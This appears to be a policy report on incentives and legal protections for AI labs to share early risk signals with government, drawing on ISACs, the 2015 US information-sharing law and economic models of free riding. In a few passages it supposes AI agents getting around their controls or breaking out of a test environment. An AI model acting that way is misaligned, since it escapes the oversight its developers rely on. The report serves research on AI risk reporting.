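# Reporting early risk signals from AI labs to government: lessons from information-sharing centres, aviation and drug safety

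## Why firms hold back early warnings, and who would receive them

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The laws that regulate them use the term "frontier developers". A lab trains and tests a model, and often uses it internally, before any customer sees it. Its staff are therefore usually the first to notice problems, such as a model giving more help with a dangerous pathogen than anyone expected, an AI agent getting around its controls during a test, or a flaw that would let an outsider copy the model. An early risk signal is information like this, which suggests a hazard before serious harm has occurred. It may be a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, or only a test result that worries the people who ran the test.

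According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), other developers can revise their own safety policies when a lab warns them of a new capability or risk, and government officials need the same detail to understand the danger. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often labs share such warnings. When the Future of Life Institute looked for OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents, it found no information (*Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

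### The three government bodies

Two of the three bodies that would most naturally receive a lab's warning are AI safety institutes, government organisations that test advanced models and study their risks. The American one, in the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report keeps the older abbreviation, CAISI. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out its remit in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*: to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security,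 and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government. NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in 2026, but CAISI's remit includes no power to make a lab report anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, also tests models in partnership with the companies that build them. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to impose requirements on labs.

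The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and fine the company that provides it.

A lab would consider more than formal powers. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said in the same story that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there. Some observers think closeness to the president could bring the centre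 prominence and money, but a lab deciding how frank to be has to guess who else in the government will read what it tells the technical staff.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" almost interchangeably, but the differences matter for early signals. The definitions below follow *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest labs.

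| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, ahead of any particular event | After a defined event, within a set period | At once, while the incident unfolds |
| Direction | Both ways, among several parties | One way, usually from firm to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Keeping the authority aware of what has happened | Containing the damage and repairing it |

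Suppose an AI agent under test breaks into a computer outside its test environment. The engineers who cut off its access and work out what it touched are responding to the incident. If a law lists such a break-in as a reportable event, the lab's notice to the authority is incident reporting. When the lab later tells other developers and an AI safety institute which monitoring tool caught the agent, that is information sharing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, similarly treats "Respond" and "Report" as separate stages and puts notice to government under "Report".

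If the agent tried to break in and failed, the engineers would have little to contain, and quite possibly no law would count the attempt as an incident. Anyone else would then hear of it only through information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, because a mandatory duty with too broad a trigger would make serious reports harder to find and discourage firms from volunteering the rest. It also warns that firms will hold back in a sharing forum if what they say there can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in narrow duties, so the argument needs some discounting, but the worry about volume is reasonable for an office of CAISI's size. The Forum's position doesn't explain why a firm would volunteer anything at all. The US government hasn't settled how such sharing should work, either. NIST's *Workshop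 on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, still listed incident information sharing and who is responsible for what as future work.

### What a firm risks by speaking

A company's lawyer will probably think of liability first. A report is a dated admission that the firm knew of a hazard. If someone is later harmed, a plaintiff can ask a court to make the firm hand over the report, then use it as evidence that the accident was foreseeable. An enforcement agency can use it the same way, and the body that receives the report may open an investigation itself or pass the report to another that will. The report could also become public. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005), a study of firms that exchange news of computer break-ins, mentions US companies' fears that the Freedom of Information Act,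 which lets the public request federal records, would expose what they had shared, and that they might face liability for information they gave in good faith.

Firms may hold back warnings to protect their reputation. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a 2002 survey in which IT executives worried more about the effect of security breaches on consumer confidence than about the direct financial losses. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argue that AI developers face a collective action problem. A developer that discloses incidents in its own systems looks worse than a rival that has had the same incidents and kept quiet, so each waits for the others. They suggest that, until regulation requires disclosure, developers could report anonymously to a trusted third party that removes identifying details.

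Firms need to be able to trust the third party to keep their reports confidential. In January 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, cut its ties with CERT, the government-sponsored centre to which firms reported internet security flaws, saying that CERT had passed its findings to outsiders, including potential competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose also recount a case from the same period in which a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and posted the details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. An AI lab has at least as much to lose from a leak of this kind. To explain how a model acquired a dangerous ability, the lab may have to describe how it trained the model, which its rivals would like to know.

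Antitrust law is also an obstacle, though mainly to exchanges between labs and much less to a lab's report to a government body. Labs that discuss which capabilities are too dangerous to release may end up agreeing on what to sell and when, and competition law forbids some agreements of that sort. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, society is better off when firms coordinate on security, but if they use the same meetings to fix prices, the higher prices reduce welfare. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favour a law that permits security coordination but bars price-fixing.

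### Free riding

A firm with none of these fears might still keep quiet. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) shows why with a model of two firms, each of which could lose a fixed sum in a computer breach. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security and passes some fraction of what it learns to the other. The model excludes competition, so neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach, and it assumes that sharing itself costs nothing.

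One of their examples can be illustrated with invented numbers. A breach costs 100, and a firm that spends x on its own security and receives knowledge worth y from its partner suffers one with probability 1/((x+1)(y+1)). A firm that receives nothing does best to spend 9, which gives it a 1 in 10 chance of a breach and a total expected cost of 10 + 9 = 19. If both firms pass on three quarters of what they learn, each needs to spend only 4 and receives knowledge worth 3. Each firm's chance of a breach then falls to 1 in 20, and its total expected cost to 5 + 4 = 9.

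But if one firm stops sharing while the other keeps to the agreement, the firm that still shares learns nothing and has to spend 9 again, which returns its total cost to 19. The firm that stopped sharing benefits from three quarters of that larger spending. Its own spending drops to about 2.6 and its total cost to about 6.2, well below the 9 it would pay by sharing. It gains by withholding information, even though sharing is free, because a partner that receives nothing spends more and so has more to share. Each firm can foresee this. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when firms may choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is one in which neither shares anything and both end up at 19.

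In the model, sharing information always lowers total costs, but it doesn't always make systems safer, because firms may respond by spending less on security. In a second numerical example, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when it receives shared information, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent.

Gordon and colleagues' remedy is to charge each member for the losses the other members actually suffer and pay each a fixed subsidy in return, so that a firm that withholds a useful warning pays for the resulting losses. The body running the scheme would need to know every member's potential losses and how spending reduces them, which is hard even for ordinary computer breaches. Nobody has such figures for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and most of the losses in that case would fall on people outside any sharing body.

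Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers' reactions. In their model, two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing can reduce a firm's sales if news of its breaches leaks and drives buyers away, but it can also increase them because buyers trust a firm more when they know it learns from its competitor. If one firm's sharing raises demand for the other's product on balance, both firms share some information but never all of it, and each shares more when the other does. Closer competition can increase sharing, because firms whose products are near substitutes are keen to avoid a price war, and in this model sharing softens price competition. If the net effect on demand is negative, however, the firms share nothing. Even when it is positive, they share less than would maximise their joint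 profits, which is in turn less than would be best for society.

Which of the two models fits AI labs better depends partly on whether customers would buy more from a lab because it reports its early risk signals. A large business customer might value a lab's public commitment to a reporting scheme, but it cannot reward a confidential warning that it never hears about. Both models also concern firms that learn from each other, whereas a lab that reports to a government body gets back only what that body chooses to share. On balance, the incentive problem looks worse for early risk signals than for the computer breaches these economists had in mind. That judgement rests on theory, and Gordon and colleagues complained that the evidence on how firms behave was mostly anecdotal.

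### A simple decision rule

It is possible to put most of these considerations into one inequality. A firm shares a signal if

B + qF > pL + C

Here B is what the firm gains by sharing, such as useful warnings in return, q is the chance of a penalty for silence, and F is the size of that penalty. Among the reasons not to share, p is the chance of a legal loss from reporting, L is the size of that loss, and C is the competitive cost from customers leaving and secrets reaching rivals.

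Suppose, purely for illustration, that B = 2, q = 0.1, F = 20, L = 50 and C = 1. The left side is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4. If the chance of a legal loss is p = 0.1, the right side is 0.1 × 50 + 1 = 6, and the firm stays silent. Suppose the law then adds a use restriction, which limits what the recipient may do with a report, for example by barring its use in enforcement. If this cuts p to 0.04, the right side falls to 0.04 × 50 + 1 = 3, and the firm shares. With these numbers, the firm shares whenever p is below 0.06.

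Two other changes are not enough on their own to make the firm report. Perfect secrecy would bring C down to zero, but the original comparison would then be 4 against 5, and the firm would still say nothing. Doubling the chance of a penalty for silence, to 0.2, produces only a tie at 6. The problem is harder when nobody outside the firm could ever discover the signal, so that q is zero. A lab with a worrying internal test result is roughly in this position, since there is no victim and no outsider saw anything. The left side is then just 2, which is less than 3, so the use restriction that worked before is no longer enough. Either p must fall below 0.02 or the firm must get something more valuable for its report.

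The inequality does not include the benefit to everyone else, so neither side changes even if a warning would spare the public a loss of 1,000.

No lab can estimate these values precisely. A cautious legal department may treat p as large because no court has yet ruled on such a report. The terms also interact. A law that punishes silence but lets the regulator use reports against those who file them raises both sides of the comparison. The rule still shows which factors matter, and it leads to four questions that apply to pilots and drug manufacturers as well as to AI labs.

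1. Why report? The reason may be a legal duty, a penalty for silence or something useful in return, and a scheme that offers none of these relies on goodwill.
2. Who can identify the reporter? De-identification, the removal of details that would reveal who made a report or whom it concerns, lowers both the legal and the competitive cost. It may also make it harder for the recipient to ask a follow-up question.
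3. What does the law protect? A use restriction limits the recipient. A safe harbour shields a firm from specified legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. Either may leave other routes open, such as a private lawsuit.
4. Who acts on the report? As the Frontier Model Forum notes, a mechanism for receiving reports is not the same as the capacity to act on them, and a firm that never sees a warning put to use has little reason to send the next one.

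## Information sharing and analysis centres

Competing firms have exchanged warnings about computer attacks for more than 25 years, mostly through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each of which serves one sector. The idea comes from *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63), President Clinton's 1998 plan to protect power, banking, telecommunications and other essential systems from attack. The directive expanded an FBI unit into a national warning centre and told officials to encourage companies to set up their own centre. The companies' centre would collect reports of attacks and weaknesses, remove sensitive details, and pass the rest to industry and the FBI.

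The government left the design to the companies. Clinton preferred voluntary participation, with regulation only if the market failed. In his directive, he suggested a centre with no regulatory or police role. He also ordered a study of the liability companies might face for sharing information, so officials knew about the legal problem from the start.

PDD-63 called for a single centre, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, says no such centre emerged and individual sectors founded their own. Some gave the job to a body they already had. An existing coordinating centre became the telecoms ISAC in early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications. The electricity industry placed its centre, the E-ISAC, inside the organisation that sets its reliability standards. The financial sector's FS-ISAC is a non-profit run by its members.

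Funding also varies. Many ISACs charge their members a fee, but the E-ISAC charges nothing for general membership. The federal government has paid part of the cost of a few, including MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, which it helped fund until 2025.

### A warning's path through FS-ISAC

Suppose a bank's security staff notice someone trying to get into its payment system through an unknown software flaw. The attempt fails and no customer loses money. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the bank doesn't have to tell anyone about this near miss, but FS-ISAC encourages it to, and lists attempted account takeovers and suspected software flaws among the things worth submitting.

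The bank can post the warning on FS-ISAC's sharing platform, email it to other members or send it to FS-ISAC's analysts. Software confirms that the sender is a member, extracts the "indicators of compromise" (technical traces of an attack, such as the internet address it came from) and checks them against earlier reports and outside databases. Analysts assess the submission, and FS-ISAC issues an alert that leaves out the bank's name unless the bank has explicitly agreed to be named. The arrangement is confidential rather than anonymous, because FS-ISAC's staff know who sent the warning and could ask the bank follow-up questions, but the other members don't know who sent it.

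The bank also decides how widely the warning may be shared by marking it under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes common in cybersecurity. A warning with no colour is treated as AMBER.

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the audience that the source specifies |
| AMBER | Staff in a member organisation who need to know, and its service providers if a contract binds them to confidentiality |
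| GREEN | Also peers and trusted partners in government and other infrastructure sectors, but not through public channels |
| WHITE | Anyone, subject to copyright |

Other centres use a newer version of the protocol, which renames WHITE as CLEAR and adds AMBER+STRICT, a marking that keeps information inside the recipient's own organisation. RH-ISAC's *Data Handling Policy*, which covers retail and hospitality firms, has five markings.

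FS-ISAC then sends the alert to members grouped by region, shared interests and level of membership. Some members also take an automated feed, so their systems can use the indicators without anyone reading the alert. US banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose an official form of limited participation that lets them receive information without contributing any. They get only critical notices and have no access to the platforms where members share.

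FS-ISAC gives the government much less information than it gives its members. It keeps regulators out of its member channels, apart from authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems. It has liaison staff with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but it gives them a member's information only with that member's permission and without the member's name. Central banks and regulators have a separate forum, for which FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules* promise that anonymous submissions will stay anonymous. A bank can therefore warn its competitors about an attack without its supervisor hearing about it. That may well be why banks are willing to share warnings, but it makes FS-ISAC a weak model for getting warnings to a government body.

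FS-ISAC's rules also cannot stop a court from ordering a member to disclose confidential information. A firm that receives a subpoena for such information only has to try to notify FS-ISAC before disclosing it, so that those affected can ask a judge to limit the disclosure. Stronger protection had to come from Congress, which passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), credits the 2015 Act with helping firms and the government share information.

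### An ISAC inside an enforcement body

The E-ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that the industry created and that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees. NERC writes reliability and security standards for the grid, and its enforcement staff can fine a company millions of dollars for breaking them. A utility that tells the E-ISAC about a weakness may therefore be revealing a violation to staff of the same organisation that could fine it.

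NERC tries to keep E-ISAC staff and compliance staff apart. It told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that its code of conduct forbids E-ISAC staff to share information about possible violations, and forbids compliance staff to seek it from them. The two groups have separate computer networks and work on opposite sides of a wall in NERC's Washington office, with badge-locked doors between them. NERC said in 2023 that these arrangements had worked "without fail".

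Some utilities still don't trust the separation. In interviews for CSC 2.0 (2023), a review by a group that continues the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, industry and government experts said that companies' lawyers sometimes advise against sharing certain information with the E-ISAC for liability reasons. The review gives no figure for how many companies this affects. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, told Utility Dive that the concern was overblown, but conceded that the separation had not reassured the lawyers.

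*Grid monitor gambles on more utility information-sharing* (Sobczak, 2018) had already quoted another consultant, Patrick Miller, as saying that "what's volunteered is very little". The article also reports that FERC officials had seen no reports of cyber incidents on the US grid in two years, and that the Department of Energy had recorded eight since 2015. The Department of Homeland Security, which promised to anonymise utilities' reports and shield them from public records requests, counted dozens of energy-sector incidents a year. This fits the view that protection brings in reports, but the comparison is weak because the agencies covered different things and the duty to tell NERC applied only to attacks that threatened the grid's reliability.

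None of these accounts includes a leak from the E-ISAC to NERC's enforcers. The true value of p in the previous section's decision rule, the chance of a legal loss from reporting, may therefore be close to zero. But a utility's lawyer has to act on an estimate of p, and cannot check whether the E-ISAC keeps reports from the enforcers. In 2018 the E-ISAC began inviting security staff from public power companies to its offices to see the separation for themselves. This is a sensible response, though it reaches engineers more readily than lawyers. Miller wanted to move the centre out of NERC and copy aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the regulator. CSC 2.0 rejected a move, arguing that the E-ISAC would probably lose important funding and relationships. It also reported that industry experts rank the E-ISAC among the best ISACs, so distrust has limited the centre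 but has not ruined it.

### Who contributes and who only receives

Direct figures on how much each member contributes to an ISAC are scarce. The nearest substitute is GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a 2023 review of how federal agencies and infrastructure companies exchange threat information. GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside organisations, such as industry councils and ISACs, what helped or hindered this exchange. Nine agencies named limited voluntary sharing by companies as a problem, but none of the outside organisations did. Four of the outside organisations said the government held back classified or sensitive information, four said the information it sent was not specific enough to act on, and three said it sent information too late. In one case, the FBI warned of attacks on election officials five months after they had happened.

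Participation in several federal schemes was very low. CISA officials told GAO that they received very few voluntary incident reports, and that only about 15 organisations had joined a CISA service for detecting intrusions, which the agency then planned to close. The E-ISAC and the Department of Energy run a programme that places sensors on energy companies' networks and analyses the data they collect. In June 2022, 68 of the more than 3,000 eligible companies took part, or about 2 per cent. Those companies probably cover a much larger share of the grid, because many of the sensors are on the networks of major utilities. Participation was higher in a Defense Department programme, through which more than 1,000 companies shared information.

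Small organisations often have little information to share. Some have 10 to 15 employees and nobody who works on cybersecurity, and CISA officials said it may make sense for a company short of money to replace outdated equipment before putting time into sharing. The American Public Power Association surveyed its member utilities and found that many also lacked the staff and money to sort through the alerts they received. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists company size among the difficulties of sharing information in the energy sector.

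It is harder to establish whether all this sharing improves defence. GAO found that the government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy included eight initiatives on information sharing but no measures of whether they worked. NERC acknowledged in 2018 that the success of its expanded programmes would be difficult to measure. There are good examples of sharing, such as the exchange of attack indicators in December 2021, when hackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software, but they don't show how many break-ins were prevented. Comparing members with non-members would not settle the question either, because firms that care about security are more likely to join. The water sector's ISAC offers training and a library of technical guidance, but CSC 2.0 still rates the sector among the weakest in cybersecurity, mainly because the government agency responsible for it has too little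 staff and money. An ISAC is therefore at best one of several contributors to good security, and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

### MS-ISAC after the federal cuts

For more than 20 years, federal money allowed the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) to offer free membership to state and local governments. In March 2025 the federal government announced a $10 million cut, as Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reports. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, paid for the affected services itself for about six months. Federal support ended on 30 September 2025, and MS-ISAC began to charge for membership. CISA said it would help state and local governments through grants and free services instead.

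MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day it lost its funding, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of 70 per cent, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding and thousands* (2026). Just over half of the remaining members were local bodies whose state had paid for their membership. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, so nearly 500 local organisations lost access. Kentucky left because it judged membership not worth the price. MS-ISAC also cut staff and automated some of their work.

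Although 70 per cent of the members had gone after the cuts, the centre reported only slight dips in the data it collects from some 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors. Its operator, the Center for Internet Security, had argued in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the new model would have a minimal effect on its threat intelligence. If so, most of the members that left had been free riding, supplying very little of the data. This reading needs some caution, because the operator wants to sell memberships, and because thousands of local governments had neither paid nor cancelled by June 2026, so some of their sensors may still have been running.

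Members that supplied little information were not necessarily a burden. A small town that uses a warning to block an attack makes its hospital or water supply safer and takes nothing from anyone else. The federal subsidy paid for protection in places that could not afford it, and those places lost the most when it ended.

### Voluntary membership and free riding

Defenders of ISACs often credit their success to voluntary participation. Bill Lawrence, who ran the E-ISAC in 2018, warned that if utilities had to report certain findings, they might be less inclined to look for them. This concern is serious, and it applies equally to an AI lab deciding which dangerous capabilities to test for. Firms have also paid for ISAC membership for decades, which they would probably not do if they got nothing from it.

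The evidence shows that voluntary rules persuade firms to join, but not that they persuade them to contribute. Neither FS-ISAC nor the E-ISAC makes access depend on having shared anything, and Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that in that case firms will use others' information and share none of their own. Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company that suffered a ransomware attack in 2021, had earlier declined several government offers to assess its security, and had no duty to report the breach. The government then made reporting compulsory for pipelines. CSC 2.0 concluded that voluntary partnerships had reached their limits, and that some sectors would need a mix of regulation and incentives.

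Firms share more than the model predicts, and personal trust seems to be a large part of the reason. Twenty of the 21 organisations in GAO's review said that strong relationships helped. An analyst who has worked with a counterpart at another bank knows how that person will treat a warning, and may need a favour in return later. But CSC 2.0 points out that these relationships belong to individuals, so they have to be rebuilt when someone leaves, and that companies nobody knows are easy to overlook.

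Membership rules can have some of the same effect among strangers. FS-ISAC considers members' records of sharing when it chooses among volunteers for the committees that set its regional threat levels, which gives active contributors some influence in return. It counts publicly available information as a submission only if the member can link it to something that happened at its own firm. The *Operating Rules* (2026) of CI-ISAC, an Australian centre, address the fear of competitors directly by forbidding members to use what they learn there for competitive advantage. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since a firm that changes its plans after reading a rival's warning can give another reason for the change.

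The type of information probably matters more than any of these rules. A bank that shares an attacker's internet address reveals almost nothing about its own products, and the attacker threatens other banks too. An AI lab could report an attempt to steal its model on much the same terms, and a centre like the proposed AI-ISAC might handle such reports well. But a lab that finds its own model giving dangerous help with a pathogen would be reporting a problem with the product it sells. That is much closer to a utility admitting that it has broken a standard, the kind of information that utilities' lawyers have sometimes told them to keep from the E-ISAC.

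## The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

When lawyers advise a company to keep a security problem to itself, they are usually worried about lawsuits, regulators or antitrust law. Congress addressed all three concerns in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015. The Act allows companies to share two kinds of information with each other and with the government, and protects those that do, but it doesn't require anyone to share.

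A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as an attacker's reconnaissance, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is a technique, device or procedure that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, such as a rule that blocks a malicious program. The company must share for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system or the data on it. The Act does not protect other information.

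### The protections and their conditions

The Act's protection against lawsuits is strong but narrow. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a case against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator, if the company followed the Act's rules. To qualify, a company that sends indicators to the federal government electronically must normally use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The main exceptions are for a regulated company that tells its own regulator about a threat, and for follow-up messages about an indicator already shared. A bank that emails a new indicator to the FBI loses this protection but keeps the Act's others. An AI lab that emailed CAISI would be in much the same position, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The President may designate another department, except Defense, to run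 a similar channel, so Commerce could in principle have one.

The protection also covers only lawsuits about the sharing itself. Suppose hackers steal patient records from a hospital, which then shares details of the attack. The patients can't sue the hospital for sharing those details, but they can still sue it for poor security, and the Act doesn't stop them from using the shared details as evidence.

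Under the Act, companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other with a threat, if the aim is to prevent, investigate or mitigate that threat. The Act does not protect price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans. This is close to the law that Gal-Or and Ghose recommended ten years earlier.

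Agencies must refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for anything a company shares under the 2015 Act, and state and local public-records laws do not apply to it either. A company can designate what it submits to the federal government as its own proprietary information. Submitting information to the government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, but this rule does not cover sharing with competitors, so a company that reveals a secret to them needs a contract to protect it.

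Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows is about a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by reviewing each indicator or by using software. A report about a fraudulent email, for example, would normally include the sender's address but not the names of the employees who received it.

Federal, state and local authorities may not use shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. The Act extends this to activities "pursuant to mandatory standards", but those words fit a company that follows a standard better than one that breaks it, so a utility that has violated a NERC standard can't be sure of protection. Regulators may use shared information when they develop rules on the security of information systems, and they can still use their ordinary powers to get the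 same facts from the company. Law enforcement may use shared information against certain crimes, including computer fraud, espionage and specific threats of death or serious economic harm.

The Act does little about free riding, because it does not permit federal agencies to demand indicators from companies or to make a company's access to the government's indicators depend on its own contributions.

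Ten years of protection under the Act haven't removed the fears it was meant to address. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is a review by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of several federal departments. In it, the Justice Department reported that some companies still expect antitrust problems if they share threat information, and that some expect trouble with regulators if they cooperate with law enforcement. Senior prosecutors who review hacking cases generally could not recall a criminal prosecution that used information shared under the Act as evidence, although the department keeps no count. As with the E-ISAC, companies may be overestimating the risk. But the prosecutors' recollections don't cover private lawsuits, which a company's lawyer may fear more.

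### Automated Indicator Sharing

The Act also required DHS to build a way for companies to send it indicators. In 2016 the department launched a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). A participant's computer sends an indicator in a standard format. Software then checks it for personal data and refers doubtful cases to a human reviewer. CISA, the agency that runs the service, removes the source's identity and passes the indicator to other participants' computers, with a score that helps them decide whether to use it. CISA needs a company's consent before it tells other agencies who sent an indicator.

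GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* credits the Act with automated tools of this kind and says companies previously had no readily available way to share threat information. The second claim is too strong, since ISACs had existed for about 15 years, but machine-to-machine exchange with the government on this scale was new.

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The indicator column includes defensive measures.

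| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell by more than half and the number of indicators by 93 per cent. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA having no strategy to recruit and keep them. CISA stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and a reorganisation ended its plan for an online marketplace to advertise AIS. One major organisation found out about AIS only through its own research. But the pause in promotion can't explain the largest fall in participants, because their number had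 already dropped from 304 to 150 by 2021.

The number of indicators collapsed because a single federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million of them, stopped sharing in 2022 over unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. The protection against lawsuits covers private companies, so it was irrelevant to this agency's decision. Other federal bodies have also been reluctant to contribute. Some told CISA that they did not want to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders, or that they had nothing unique to offer. Companies presumably have similar reasons for not sharing, which legal protection would not remove.

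The recovery in 2024 depended almost entirely on one new participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passes on indicators from its own users. It supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The total is the sum of the two collections. The platform contributed more than 4 million indicators to each, and if these were mostly the same, AIS counted most of them twice.

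Volume is a poor measure of usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing. The Commerce Department complained that many indicators lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security centre chose not to connect to AIS, and said that information from CISA reached it weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Ten private participants told DHS OIG that they found the service useful, but the inspector general had approached 135, and those who answered may have been the most satisfied.

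The legal protections applied throughout these years, so they can't account for such large swings. The figures also don't show how much companies would have shared without the protections. CISA officials expected less sharing if the Act expired. They put the cost of AIS at $1 million a month and had not decided its long-term future by the Act's first expiry date.

### Two lapses

Congress set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed from 1 October until 12 November 2025, when a temporary funding law revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February. In principle, researchers could use these gaps to compare sharing with and without legal protection.

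In practice, the comparison is weak. The first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, so a fall in sharing with CISA could have been caused as easily by a shortage of staff as by the loss of legal protection. The second lapse lasted only four days. Companies also had reason to expect renewal, and the Act continued to protect information they had shared before it expired. Contracts and membership rules, such as those of FS-ISAC, remained in force throughout.

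Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. This is plausible, since a company with a sharing agreement has less to decide than one whose lawyers are considering it for the first time. But Daniel was describing the whole year of short extensions, not the lapses alone, and he gave no figures. No agency or ISAC seems to have published a count of indicators before, during and after either lapse.

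Business groups take a stronger view. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 of them wrote to Congress on 1 November 2026 to ask for a ten-year extension. They argued that AI now shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that companies can share quickly only if they have legal certainty. The groups want the protection for their members, and the law has lapsed twice with no visible collapse in sharing, which is some evidence against their argument. It is weaker evidence against the view that companies would slowly withdraw if the protection ended permanently.

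### The dispute over renewal

The current extension, in Public Law 119-103, ends on 11 December 2026. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) still gave that date on 23 November. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the extension as part of another short-term funding package. The House of Representatives has included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none.

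The dispute is about online speech and has little to do with information sharing. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only with an amendment that bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to contacts that federal agencies, including CISA, had with those companies under President Biden. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which is also abbreviated as CISA. The Biden administration denied that the work limited free speech. The Trump administration says it has ended such work and wants Congress to renew the law without conditions.

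Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the Act until 2035. One would make no other changes, and the other would also rename the Act and retroactively protect companies for what they shared during the first lapse. A House committee unanimously approved its own ten-year bill in 2025, but the full House has not voted on it. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, so Paul will lose the chair in January, and Peters is retiring. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal that gives Congress time to update the Act for AI.

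### Three signals from an AI lab

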